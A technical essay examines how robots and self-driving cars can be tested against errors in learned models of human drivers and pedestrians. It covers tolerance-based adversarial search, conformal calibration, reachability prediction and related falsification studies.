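Repeating questions would not reveal a consistent misperception. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people rated a simulated robot hand from video. Some believed the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, and approved. Lang and Forré propose modelling what evaluators believe they saw and interpreting their feedback as a judgment of that. Someone watching two cars from above could misjudge the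 gap between them in the same way, and her answer would then describe her preference between the trajectories she thought she saw.

Estimating δ from people's answers also assumes that their stated preferences match their behaviour. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that the two can differ, but consider stated preference a reasonable estimate for this purpose. The risk depends on the direction of the difference. Suppose a model learned from calm driving in a simulator is too cautious. If a person answering at a desk prefers the trajectory that leaves more room, she will agree with the model, and the estimated δ will be small. But she may drive closer to other cars when she is late for work, and the small δ will exclude that behaviour from the search.

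The assumption that the errors on A and B are independent draws from one distribution is doubtful, because a missing feature affects similar trajectories in similar ways. If the learned reward for closeness to the white car is wrong, the errors on any two trajectories that pass close to it will be much the same and will cancel in χ. Questions about similar trajectories will therefore make the model look accurate. The search, however, compares u* with actions that may look very different, including crashes. Because u* has the highest learned reward of all the available actions, it is also more likely than a random trajectory to be overrated. The values of χ that matter to the search are thus probably larger than those in the questions.

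Answers about the same scene, or from the same person, also provide less information than the same number of unrelated answers. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) handles a similar problem in calibrating a safety margin for cars by treating each drive as one data point and keeping only its largest error.

The assumption of symmetry does little harm. It is needed only to recover the distribution of a single error, and the distribution of χ should be symmetric anyway because swapping the labels A and B changes its sign. The estimate may still be asymmetric, but a designer can fix that by entering every answer twice, once with the labels swapped.

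### Typical trajectories and exceptions

A more serious problem, even if all these assumptions hold, is that the theorem requires a bound on every trajectory and a quantile covers only most of them. Suppose that each trajectory independently has a 5% chance of an error beyond the tolerance. The chance that at least one of 100 trajectories exceeds it is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If each has a 26% chance, the chance that at least one exceeds it reaches 95% with ten trajectories.

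Exceptions matter because people are more likely to choose them. A driver takes the action with the highest true reward, so from many possible actions she will tend to choose one that the model underrates. If the model underrates a dangerous action by more than the tolerance, the driver may take it even though the search leaves it out. The search looks for the worst case among the actions it includes, so its result depends on whether those include the unusual ones.

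A driver has infinitely many possible actions. If their errors were independent, any error that the distribution allows would occur for some action, and only the largest possible error would be a safe bound. But neighbouring trajectories share most of their error, so the effective number of independent trajectories is smaller, though Sadigh and colleagues do not estimate it. If it were 1,000, a 95% chance that no error exceeded the bound would require each error to have a probability of only about one in 19,500 of exceeding it. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take nearly 60,000 observations with no error above the bound, even if each observation revealed the full size of χ.

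Sadigh and colleagues write that the quantile lets them give "statistical verification guarantees". The quantile supports a claim about a pair of trajectories drawn in the same way as those in the questions, but it does not guarantee that no driver within the estimated error can make the plan fail.

### What observed behaviour requires

Recorded driving gives a lower bound on δ without asking people any questions. If a driver takes an action whose reward gap is g, a reward function within δ of the learned one can make that action optimal only if 2δ exceeds g. So if the driver was acting on her true reward, δ must be greater than g/2.

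This is easy to compute because the planner already computes the driver's best action under the learned reward. In the invented lane change with four actions, one recording of a driver speeding up would show that δ must be above 0.15, the value at which that plan fails.

Answers to questions bound δ in the same way. If a person prefers the trajectory that the model scores lower by g, δ must exceed g/2. In the case with six answers, the person contradicted the model twice, both times on trajectories whose learned scores differed by 0.1. Those answers prove only that δ is above 0.05. The estimate of δ was 0.1, and the rest of it comes from the statistical method.

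The gap gives only a lower bound on δ. If a thousand drivers do exactly what the model predicts, they all have a gap of zero, but this does not prove that the next driver will. The bound also counts the whole gap as error in the reward. If a driver may fall short of her own best by up to c through carelessness, her action shows only that δ is above (g − c)/2.

Lazzati and colleagues score reward functions by averaging this gap over situations, and call the result (non)compatibility. In their example, a person who can choose a muffin, a cake or a soup eats the muffin. One candidate reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Another gives the cake 1 and the other two 0. Both wrongly make the cake the best choice, so a method that accepts only rewards under which the person is optimal rejects both. Their (non)compatibility is 0.01 and 1 respectively, so the first needs a tolerance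 δ just above 0.005 and the second a δ above 0.5.

Lazzati and colleagues prefer this graded measure partly because the gap is easier to estimate than the full set of rewards under which a person is optimal. They prove that learning the full set can take at least as many observations of the person as there are states, even when the rewards and the dynamics are linear in known features. That is infeasible for driving, where the states are continuous. Estimating the gap requires only the average learned reward of the recorded behaviour and an estimate of the best achievable reward.

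However, the average gap is too lenient a measure for a safety test. If 99 drivers have a gap of zero and one has a gap of 2, the average is 0.02, although the last driver requires a δ above 1. The average also depends on the scale of the rewards, and a reward function that is zero everywhere counts as perfectly compatible with any behaviour. Lazzati and colleagues limit the reward of each step to between −1 and 1, which stops rewards from growing without limit but not from shrinking.

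### Calibrating on drivers the model has not seen

A quantile of g over many drivers is less forgiving than the average and avoids much of the trouble with exceptions. We can choose it by conformal prediction, which uses a model's errors on held-out data to build a range that will contain the next observation with a chosen probability. We fit the reward on some drivers, compute g for n others, and sort these n gaps from smallest to largest. We then set 2δ just above the gap in position (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up. With 99 drivers, this is the 95th smallest gap. The next driver's gap will be below 2δ with a probability of at least 95%, whatever the distribution of gaps, provided that she and the n drivers are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A 95% level requires n to be at least 19, and a 99.9% level requires at least 999.

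Unlike the distribution of χ, these gaps come from actions that people chose from everything available to them, so each g already reflects the driver's own search for the best action. If the next driver's gap is below 2δ, the search considers her action. So if the search is thorough, a plan will both pass the search and fail because of the driver in at most 5% of situations.

Lin, Delage and Chan (2024), in *Conformal Inverse Optimization*, developed a similar procedure for decisions such as a driver's choice of route. They assume that people minimise a weighted sum of known costs. For each held-out decision, they find the weights closest to the fitted ones that make the decision optimal. They measure closeness by the angle between the two sets of weights, so their scale doesn't matter, and then take a quantile of the angles. In simulations with 1,000 decision-makers, the resulting sets reached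 their target coverage with only 50 held-out decisions, though they were wider than necessary. With 100 or 200, coverage was closer to the target. The method requires that some weights make each decision optimal. If none do, Lin and colleagues suggest replacing the decision with a nearby one that meets this requirement. The gap needs no such adjustment because every action has one.

Other methods calibrate the reward itself, but they rely heavily on assumptions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds ellipsoidal confidence sets around the parameters of a learned reward. These sets describe uncertainty only about the parameters, so they cannot cover a feature that the designers left out. In *LatentCP-DPO*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use people's choices between language model answers to construct sets meant to contain the unobserved difference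 in reward between two answers. Their method allows for noisy choices, but the guarantee weakens if the noise model is wrong. With one permissible setting, the sets miss the true difference at most 10% of the time if the noise model is exact, and at most 20% of the time if its choice probabilities are off by 5 percentage points on average.

For a pair of answers, each set that Liu and colleagues construct either contains every possible difference or gives only a minimum for how much better one answer is. These sets cannot give a finite tolerance because a single choice cannot rule out a very strong preference. The query method obtains a finite δ only by assuming that χ has the same distribution for every pair.

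The conformal guarantee's 95% is an average over situations, so coverage could be 99% in light traffic and 60% in tight merges. A designer who cares about merging should calibrate on merges. The design must also not use data from the held-out drivers. If engineers look at the largest gaps, add a feature to reduce them, and recompute the quantile on the same drivers, the new quantile will be too small. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) faces this problem because it tunes the shape of its sets on data, and it recalibrates on a fresh sample.

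People's reactions to the car are harder to deal with. A driver recorded among other human drivers may behave differently next to a car that nudges into her lane, so recordings from ordinary traffic are not exchangeable with the situations the car will face. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) recomputes the prediction sets for each robot plan, using simulated people who respond to that plan. This brings back the original difficulty, because the simulated people are also a model. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes the problem as circular, because a new driving policy changes how people behave and new data on people changes the policy. It updates the policy in steps and uses a form of conformal prediction that tolerates limited shifts in the data.

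A designer can also calibrate in reverse, without choosing δ first. *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) takes an uncertainty set as given and certifies its risk. For the lane change, the designer would find the δ at which the plan begins to fail, then count how many held-out drivers had a gap of at least twice that value. If none of 300 did, the true share is below 1% with 95% confidence. This share is an upper limit on the proportion of drivers who would make the plan fail, because many actions with a large gap, such as braking much too hard, leave the white car unharmed.

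## Running the search and finding the failure threshold

Given a value of δ, or a range of values to try, the search takes few steps. A program that follows Sadigh and colleagues does this:

1. Fix the starting situation x, meaning the position, heading and speed of both cars.
2. Run the robot car's planner to get its plan u_R* for the whole planning period.
3. Hold that plan fixed and find the human actions with the highest learned reward. Record this reward as R_H*.
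4. Choose δ. Among the human actions with R_H(u_H) > R_H* − 2δ, find those that make the robot's reward R_R as low as possible.
5. Repeat step 4 over a range of δ and record where R_R first falls below zero. That value is the failure threshold.

Only step 4 runs repeatedly, and between runs only one number in the constraint changes.

If the optimiser in step 3 stops short of the driver's true best action, R_H* is too low and every later search admits actions that it should exclude. For example, if R_H* is too low by 0.04, a search with δ = 0.10 allows reward gaps up to 0.24, which is what δ = 0.12 should allow. The error sometimes shows up in step 4, when the search returns an action whose learned reward is above R_H*. The program should then set R_H* to the higher value and start again from there.

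### Two driving cases

Sadigh and colleagues ran the search on two simulated encounters. One is the lane change, and in the other the white car plans to cross an intersection that the orange car is also approaching. Four numbers describe each car: its position (x, y), its heading θ and its speed v. At every time step of length dt, the driver chooses a steering input u₁ and an acceleration u₂, and the numbers change as follows:

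x ← x + dt · v · cos θ
y ← y + dt · v · sin θ
θ ← θ + dt · v · u₁
v ← v + dt · (u₂ − αv)

The constant α stands for friction. The cars in this model are points, with no width and no tyres that can skid, so the bell-shaped penalty for closeness to the other vehicle has to stand in for a collision. R_R also includes the white car's other goals, such as reaching the next lane, so a search that minimises it could in principle favour a driver who merely blocks the lane change. A designer who cares only about crashes could minimise the distance between the cars instead, because the 2δ theorem does not restrict what the search minimises.

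The unknowns are the driver's steering and acceleration at each step, so a five-step period has ten unknowns. Sadigh and colleagues used Ipopt, a program for optimisation problems with nonlinear objectives and constraints. It starts from a guess and follows the slopes of the objective and the constraint until no small change improves the result. Each search took an average of 0.25 seconds on an ordinary 2.3 GHz processor.

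| | Lane change | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Driver follows the learned reward exactly | No collision | No collision |
| Small δ | Riskier manoeuvre at 0.025 | Cars come closer at 0.015 |
| Larger δ | Collision at 0.15 | Collision at 0.05 |
| Failure threshold | 0.11 | 0.025 |
| Verdict at δ = 0.1 | Pass | Fail |

The last row uses the tolerance that Sadigh and colleagues had estimated from one person's 100 answers.

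The intersection plan is much more fragile than the lane-change plan, because its crash needs a reward gap of only about 0.05. If the learned rewards keep the scale that the noisily rational rule gives them, the crashing action at the intersection is about 95% as probable under the model as the action the car plans for, compared with about 80% for the lane change. So the intersection crash requires almost no error in the reward model.

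Sadigh and colleagues overstate the lane-change result. They write that collision avoidance fails "for any model of human" whose reward is at least 0.11 away from the learned one. The search shows only that it fails for some such model. A driver who differs only in liking braking more, for example, does not harm the white car.

### Bumps in the curve

The lowest robot reward that the search found at the intersection sometimes rises as δ increases. The true minimum cannot rise, because raising δ only adds actions to the search. Any action whose reward gap is below 2δ still qualifies at a larger δ.

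Suppose the search returns 0.3 at δ = 0.015 and 0.4 at δ = 0.020. The actions that scored 0.3 are also allowed at δ = 0.020, so the second search missed them. Sadigh and colleagues suspect that the solver got stuck in local optima. A local optimum here is a set of driver actions that no small change makes worse for the white car, even though a very different set would be worse.

They don't examine the cause further, but at least two features of the problem could produce local optima. First, a driver at an intersection can cross ahead of the white car or behind it. Both may have a high learned reward, while the actions in between lead to a collision, which the learned reward penalises. At a small δ, the allowed actions can then form two separate regions, and a solver that starts in one will usually stay there. Second, the collision penalty fades so quickly with distance that it is almost flat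 when the cars are far apart, so the solver has almost no gradient to follow towards a crash.

Local optima can make a pass wrong, but not a failure. Evaluating the two reward functions at a single action is enough to confirm a counterexample, so the intersection plan fails at δ = 0.1 however badly the solver performed elsewhere. The lane change passes only if the solver missed no counterexample within the tolerance, and its threshold is just 0.01 above that tolerance. A reported threshold is an upper bound, because a better search can lower it but not raise it. A smooth curve is weak evidence that the search succeeded, since a solver can stay in the same poor optimum over the whole range of δ.

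Sharif and Marijan (2023) note in *ReMAV* that tools for testing driving software can also get stuck in a local optimum when they are guided by feedback from earlier runs, and miss failures unrelated to that feedback.

The remedy that takes the least computation is to carry the lowest reward found so far forward to every larger δ. This removes the bumps, but it corrects only the errors that a search at a smaller δ exposed. A warm start goes a little further by beginning each search from the worst action found at the previous δ. That action is still allowed at the larger δ, so the lowest reward found cannot rise, provided the program keeps the starting point whenever the solver returns an action with a higher reward for the car. But warm starts tend to keep the whole sweep in one region.

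Random restarts reach other regions and take only a quarter of a second each. A hundred starts at each of 30 values of δ would take about twelve and a half minutes. If 5% of random starts lead to the worst crash, 59 starts have a 95% chance of finding it. Nobody knows that percentage in advance, so it makes sense to run a different kind of search as well, preferably one that does not use gradients.

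The designer can also find the failure threshold with a single optimisation instead of a sweep, by searching the driver's actions that cause a crash for the one with the highest learned reward. The threshold is half of that action's reward gap. In the invented lane change with four actions, only speeding up caused a crash, and its gap of 0.30 gives a threshold of 0.15. The search can start from a crash found earlier and adjust the driver's action to raise its learned reward while the cars still collide. Each success lowers the upper bound on the threshold. The sweep is still worth running because it shows how close the cars come to colliding before the first crash.

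### A plan that never changes

Some counterexamples may be false alarms because the search holds the white car to its first plan, while Sadigh's planner replans at every step. In a counterexample where the orange car starts to drift at step 1 and hits the white car at step 5, a replanning car would detect the drift and have several chances to brake.

*Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) studies robots that update their model of a person while watching her, and computes the shortest and longest times this learning can take. A robot that replans more slowly than the shortest time cannot react quickly enough to behaviour that its model did not predict. The paper also computes the movements that delay learning the longest. For a person walking to one of two places in a living room, this path is a zigzag.

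Some robots hardly adjust to what a person does. *HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three learned control policies for a robot arm on 13 simulated tasks in which a person instructs the robot, works alongside it, or intrudes and disrupts its work. The best policy succeeded in 53% of the tasks with an instructor and 50% of those with a collaborator. With an intruder, all three succeeded in only 10%. The robots often carried on with what they had been doing after the person interfered, and came too close to her or failed to recover. For robots like these, a search that holds the robot's plan fixed may be fairly realistic.

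HRIBench tests every policy on the same disruptions, with their timing fixed in advance to make the comparison fair, rather than searching for failures. The 10% is therefore an average over disruptions that weren't aimed at any particular robot's weaknesses, and a search that adapted to each robot would probably find worse performance. Liu and colleagues also warn that simulated people don't capture the variability of real ones. But training on the benchmark's simulated interactions carried over to a real arm, which succeeded in 13 of 30 trials, compared with 3 of 30 for an arm trained only on real demonstrations.

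Holding the plan fixed can also hide failures. After a surprising move by the driver, a replanning car may abandon the merge and swerve back just as she changes her mind. The search never scores that second plan. A plan may also pass because the collision would happen after the planning period ends. And a driver can depart slightly from the prediction in every period, each time by less than the tolerance, until the cars reach a situation that was never tested.

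The search can include these cases by running against the planner instead of one of its plans. For each candidate sequence of human actions, the program simulates a longer episode in which the car replans at every step. The 2δ theorem still applies if the planner is deterministic, because the proof needs only that each sequence of human actions leads to a single trajectory that the tolerance covers. R_H* is then the highest learned reward that the driver can get against a car that reacts to her.

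Replanning at every step makes the search take much more computation, since an episode of 50 steps requires 50 runs of the planner for every candidate. The tolerance δ will usually be larger, because it has to cover errors that add up over the whole episode. The modelled driver also becomes implausibly clever, because she foresees every reaction of the car. Gradients are hard to compute through a planner that runs again at each step, which favours methods that need only the outcome of a simulation.

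### Searching with a simulator alone

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit for this kind of search. The tester describes a scene with a few adjustable quantities and writes a requirement, such as a minimum distance from obstacles. The toolkit picks values for those quantities, runs the simulator and scores how close the run came to breaking the requirement. Passive samplers pick values at random or spread them evenly, while active samplers use the scores to choose which values to try next. Cross-entropy sampling, for example, keeps shifting its probability distribution towards the values that came closest to a failure.

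In one test, a self-driving car had to steer around a broken-down car behind some traffic cones. The search could vary the position and orientation of every object, the colour of the broken-down car, and the self-driving car's speed and reaction time. The search found that the neural network did not detect the cones when the car behind them was orange, so the self-driving car changed lanes too late and crashed. The method of Sadigh and colleagues could not have found this failure, because it varies only what the person does and assumes that the robot car perceives the scene correctly.

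Dreossi and colleagues also tested a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. Of 1,000 sampled combinations of starting position, tilt, pole length and mass, 38 led to failure. That share depends on the ranges the tester chose, so it doesn't predict how often the controller would fail in use. But it shows that random sampling can be enough when failures are this common. Rarer failures call for a search that uses earlier scores to choose what to try next. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) found that a guided search over the movements of simulated factory workers did better than a random one.

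A failure threshold applies to only one starting situation and one plan, so varying the start matters here too. The lane change could have a threshold of 0.11 from one position and 0.02 from another a few metres away. *Dynasto* (2026) trains an adversarial driver by reinforcement learning, then uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines its best candidates, to look for lanes, headings and speeds from which the recorded failing behaviour causes failures again. A designer could run a similar search around the 2δ search to look for the start with the lowest threshold.

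A single lowest threshold would still describe only one kind of failure. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) looks for many kinds at once by searching for the worst scenario at each level of chosen characteristics, such as how rationally the simulated person acts, from nearly optimal to completely random. Even with a nearly optimal person, the search found arrangements of objects that made a robot arm fail. In one, the robot correctly inferred which object the person wanted, but the layout pushed the arm towards its joint limits and forced it to replan. In the terms used for the lane change, such a plan fails with δ close to zero, and a better reward model would not help.

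### Choosing where to disturb the system

A search can also save effort by disturbing the system only where it seems likely to fail. Sharif and Marijan do this with a learned reward for the self-driving car rather than for the person. They learned the reward by applying inverse reinforcement learning to recordings of the car driving in a simulator. When the reward fell more than two standard deviations below its average, they assumed that the car's choice of action was uncertain. Only at those moments did they add tiny amounts of noise, either to the car's camera image or to the actions of nearby cars and pedestrians.

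| Where the noise went | Share of states disturbed | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| States with low learned reward | 9.8% | 34.3% |
| Random states | 49.8% | 11% |
| Every state | 100% | 11.2% |

The last row is odd, since noise in every state includes noise in the states that the reward model would have picked. The car's results without noise are also puzzling, because at a three-way intersection it left the road at a rate of 18.9%, compared with only 1% when every action of the other road users carried noise. Noise should not improve the driving that much, so some of the differences between the rows may come from chance or something the experiment did not control. Sharif and Marijan also report faster results than two earlier testing methods, but they caution that the set-ups differed too much for a fair comparison.

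*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) selects which moments to test more directly. It uses a forecaster to find near misses in simulations that ended without a failure, then makes small changes to the situation around each one. Many of these near misses turned into failures. The lane change at δ = 0.025, where the cars come close but do not collide, would be a natural place to start such a search.

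None of these programs can evaluate its own list of things to vary. In *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025) have people and chatbots do this together. They start with a simple model of a setting, such as a lunar habitat, that lists its possible states and the actions a robot can take. A scripted chatbot challenges the model by asking which changes of state are possible, what assumptions each action relies on, and whether outside sources list failures missing from the model. ChatGPT proposes additions in reply, and one of the researchers cuts them down to between two and five at each stage.

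After five rounds in each of eight settings, a standard planning program used the improved models on 400 tasks that included failures taken from outside documents. It solved 350 of them, from 32 of 50 in a nuclear-attack scenario to all 50 in home repairs. Two physical robots then handled the risks correctly in 10 of 12 trials. In the other two, the lighting affected the robots' colour detection and they missed the hazard.

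Solving a planning task shows that a safe plan exists within the model, but not that the robot is safe around people. For a learned reward model, the useful part is asking a person what the model assumes, because that person might notice a missing feature, such as the German rule about keeping right. A tolerance can be wide enough to cover the missing feature, but the search will not identify it.

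### Limits on the search

Each of these searches needs a limit on what it may change. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sets the limit with probabilities. It adds errors to the car's perceived position of the nearest vehicle, and a disturbance model assigns a probability density to each pattern of errors. The paper treats this model as an upper bound on how bad a sensor that meets its specification can be, so a car with such a sensor should be at least as safe as the simulations suggest. The model limits sensor errors roughly as δ limits errors in the reward.

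One of the paper's search methods also finds a varied set of failures instead of settling on one, because it produces a distribution of them. It samples error patterns from a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. It then retrains the model on a selection of these samples, so that each round produces more dangerous patterns.

According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), the main difficulty for all such methods is finding scenarios that cause failures and could really happen. The 2δ condition addresses only part of this difficulty. For example, if the learned reward has no feature for jerky steering, the search can use a rapid series of left and right turns that no person would make.

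## Keeping the search to actions people would plausibly take

If the limit on the driver's actions is too loose, the search finds crashes that no driver would cause, and engineers who try to prevent them may make the car too cautious to merge. If the limit is too tight, the search misses ordinary driving that the model did not predict, and a bad plan passes the test.

Programs that generate dangerous traffic for testing self-driving cars have the same problem. According to *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026), simulated road users that aim for a collision may move unnaturally, because real ones are not trying to hit anyone, while a program that imitates recorded traffic learns mostly from uneventful driving and seldom produces danger. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes earlier attempts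 at a compromise. Some search only among motions that a learned model of traffic can produce, and others add limits on how vehicles can physically move. *SaFeR* (2026) generates the surrounding traffic with a model of realistic driving and makes it more dangerous within a limit on feasibility. It warns that an overly cautious limit leaves scenarios that are feasible but too easy.

### The 2δ condition as a limit on probability

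The 2δ condition already limits how improbable the driver's actions may be. Under the noisily rational rule, the probability density of an action u, divided by that of the best action u*, is

P(u) / P(u*) = exp(R_H(u) − R_H*) = exp(−reward gap).

The condition requires a gap below 2δ, so the search may use exactly those actions whose density is more than exp(−2δ) times the peak. The 80% for the lane-change crash and the 95% for the intersection crash come from this factor. To include an action half as likely as the most likely one, δ must exceed about 0.35. To include one a hundredth as likely, it must exceed about 2.3.

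The chance that a driver stays within the allowed set is far smaller than these percentages, which compare the chances of two equally small ranges of actions. The driver chooses steering and acceleration at each of five steps, so the choice has ten dimensions. A smooth reward falls off roughly as a quadratic near its peak, so the noisily rational rule becomes a ten-dimensional bell curve. Twice the reward gap of a sequence drawn from this curve follows a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom, and the average gap is 5. Only about four sequences in a million have a gap below 0.22, the limit at the lane change's failure threshold. Allowing 95% of sequences would require a δ of about 4.6.

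If real drivers were as noisy as the fitted rule, they would almost always do something the search excludes. Real drivers are probably steadier. When no feature penalises small steering changes, those changes barely lower the reward, so a typical driver under the rule jitters the wheel.

For the same reason, lowering δ does not get rid of jerky steering. A jerky and a smooth version of the same path have nearly the same features and therefore nearly the same learned reward, so the search will usually admit both or neither. To tell them apart, the designer can add a feature for jerkiness or use another model of how people move.

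### Allowing only likely actions at every step

Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, put the limit on each action instead of the whole sequence. They predict where a pedestrian could be in the next few seconds so that a mobile robot can avoid those places. In their example, a person walks through a room towards one of two goals. For each goal, the model gives her heading a bell-shaped distribution centred on the direct line to that goal, with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. The robot keeps a probability for each goal, called its belief, and updates it by Bayes' rule as she walks.

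At each moment, the method computes the density of every heading under the current belief, discards headings whose density is below a fixed threshold (written δ in the paper and unrelated to the tolerance), and treats the rest as equally possible. It then finds every position she could reach through a sequence of allowed headings. If the robot is certain of her goal, a threshold of 0.2 per radian allows any heading within about 61 degrees of the direct line, and a threshold of 0.1 allows any within about 81 degrees.

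Her steps also change the belief, and the belief determines which headings the method allows next. The method therefore tracks position and belief together as one state z. A function V(τ, z) is zero or negative exactly where she could bring the state to z after time τ, and it changes according to a Hamilton-Jacobi equation:

∂V/∂τ + max_u ∇V · f(z, u) = 0

Here f(z, u) is the rate at which position and belief change under heading u, and the maximum is over the allowed headings only. At every point on the edge of the reachable set, the maximizing heading is the one that pushes the edge outwards fastest. Dropping the belief from each reachable state leaves the set of places where she could be.

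A worst-case prediction, which allows every heading, covers so much floor that the robot has to take long detours. A full Bayesian prediction, which weighs every future by its probability, covers less floor but depends on the model listing the right goals. Bansal and colleagues tested this by having a simulated person walk to a third goal, midway between the two in the model. The Bayesian prediction gave too little probability to the floor straight ahead of her, and the robot collided with her. The thresholded set included that floor, because someone going to either goal in the model was likely enough to walk straight ahead, and the robot went around her. An experiment with a real robot and a participant gave the same result.

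Like the 2δ theorem, the method's guarantee requires the model to be only roughly right. If every heading the real person takes with at least the threshold probability also passes the threshold under the robot's belief, the set contains every place she can reach through such headings, even if all the robot's probabilities are wrong.

Over many steps, a limit on each action is much looser than the 2δ condition. A heading at the edge of the 0.2 threshold has 39% of the peak density. If a person keeps to that heading for ten steps, her whole path has about 0.009% of the peak density, and the 2δ condition would admit it only if δ were at least about 4.7. Someone walking to an unlisted goal behaves this way, departing from the prediction in the same direction at every step, but the 2δ condition penalizes each step as a separate mistake.

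This looser limit still allows zigzags, since the pedestrian may veer 61 degrees left and then 61 degrees right. That does little harm when predicting only where she could be, because a zigzag mostly leads to places she could also reach by walking straight but more slowly. Zigzags matter more for cars, because the order of steering movements determines whether a manoeuvre is possible. The pedestrian in this model also ignores the robot, so the method in this form cannot describe a driver who brakes for a merging car.

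### Models that learn from the person they watch

When a robot learns from a person's actions, she can cause a failure without doing anything dangerous if her actions lead the robot to a wrong prediction. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* studies this by treating the learning rule as a system whose state is the robot's current estimate and whose input is the person's actions. A designer can then calculate which estimates her actions could produce, and how quickly.

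When a robot is inferring which of two goals a person has, each action it observes multiplies the odds by the ratio of that action's probabilities under the two goals. Suppose the odds start even and the robot needs 90% confidence, which is odds of 9 to 1. If each action is twice as probable under the true goal as under the other, four actions are enough. If each is only 1.1 times as probable, it takes 24. With an observation every 0.09 seconds, as in the paper's driving example, four actions take 0.4 seconds and 24 take 2.2 seconds.

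The program finds such times by working backwards from a target, such as all states where the belief in the true goal is at least 90%. At each earlier moment, it picks the action that leads closest to the target to find the shortest time, or farthest from it to find the longest. Finding the longest time requires limiting the person's actions, because someone free to do anything could abandon her goal and never reveal it. The paper allows only actions whose probability, given her true goal, is at or above a threshold.

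In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a pedestrian is walking straight ahead, but the robot initially assigns 90% probability to her moving at random. The robot takes 3.2 seconds to assign 90% probability to the truth if she walks exactly straight, and 11.2 seconds if she keeps veering by 15 degrees, the least likely heading that the threshold allows.

These times help a self-driving car decide how long to wait before committing to a plan. In a simulation in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, a car has to turn left at an intersection without traffic lights, while an oncoming driver may go straight or turn. The car can start with a plan that is safe in both cases, then switch at a chosen moment to a plan for one of them. The table compares committing after a third of a second with waiting as long as it could take to learn the driver's intention. A negative gap means that the cars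 overlapped.

| When the car commits | Starting belief about the driver | Average distance left to the goal | Average smallest gap between cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (always prepared for both) | Not used | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| After 0.33 seconds | Correct | 5.13 m | 0.19 m |
| After 0.33 seconds | Wrong | 5.13 m | −1.55 m |
| After 0.33 seconds | Even | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| After the longest learning time | Correct | 2.33 m | 0.58 m |
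| After the longest learning time | Wrong | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |
| After the longest learning time | Even | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |

Waiting kept the average gap above half a metre whatever the starting belief, and the car also got closer to its goal than when it never committed. The standard deviations, 0.77 to 0.88 metres, exceed the averages, so some runs may still have ended in contact. When the car committed early, a driver could cause a crash without being reckless, by staying ambiguous for longer than the car waited. A search against one fixed plan would not reveal this.

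The same analysis applies when the robot learns a reward function while watching a person. In a simulated bookstore, the person's reward is a weighted sum of her distance to her goal and her distance to obstacles, and the robot adjusts the weights after each step. If the robot starts with a weight of 0.9 on avoiding obstacles, it needs at least about 4.7 seconds to learn that she mainly wants to reach her goal, but if it starts at 0.25, it can learn any other weight in under 2.2 seconds. Obstacles block her direct path, so even a person who cares only about the goal first moves away from them. A fixed tolerance δ suits this model poorly because the error in the learned reward depends on where the estimate started and how long the robot has watched.

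The paper demonstrates these calculations only on models with a single unknown number. *Deception Game* (2023) extends the idea to larger problems by using adversarial reinforcement learning, in which the robot and a simulated opponent learn by playing against each other. The method also tracks the robot's beliefs together with the physical state.

### An adversary limited by a learned predictor

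In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) train a robot arm in this way. The robot and a person each reach for one of four objects, two mugs and two bottles, without knowing which one the other wants. A learned predictor gives a probability distribution over the person's next movements given the robot's plan, so it can represent how she reacts to the robot. During training, an adversary controls her arm but may only use torques within a range taken from the predictor. The range runs from the smallest to the largest torque in the trajectories whose predicted density exceeds a threshold.

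This limit is looser than it sounds, because it ignores the order of the torques. If the likely trajectories contain a strong push at one moment and a strong pull at another, the adversary can alternate between the two at every step, and the resulting motion need not resemble any trajectory that the predictor rates as likely.

Pandya and colleagues compared several robots over 1,000 simulated trials each.

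| How the robot learned to avoid the person | Collisions | Reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Against an adversary without a predictor | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Against an adversary limited by a predictor that ignores the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| Against an adversary limited by a predictor that uses the robot's plan | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

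The limit made the robot faster but barely changed how often it finished. The difference between 14 and 19 collisions in 1,000 trials could be due to chance. The simulated people in the predictor's training data chose their objects by a hand-written rule, so their choices were easier to predict than real people's would be.

### Learning the limit from broken norms

Recordings of real people can also be used to limit the search, but they contain no examples of what people would not do. Sohani, Oh and Wang (2019), in *A Data-driven, Falsification-based Model of Human Driver Behavior*, produced such examples by falsification. They took 556 recorded drives through an intersection in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and wrote down driving norms with adjustable numbers, such as never exceeding a certain speed, or driving slowly close to the intersection when the light has been red for some time. For each norm,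 a program found the strictest numbers that the recordings satisfied. The maximum speed came out at 25.5 metres per second, about 60% above the posted limit, because it had to accommodate the fastest recorded driver.

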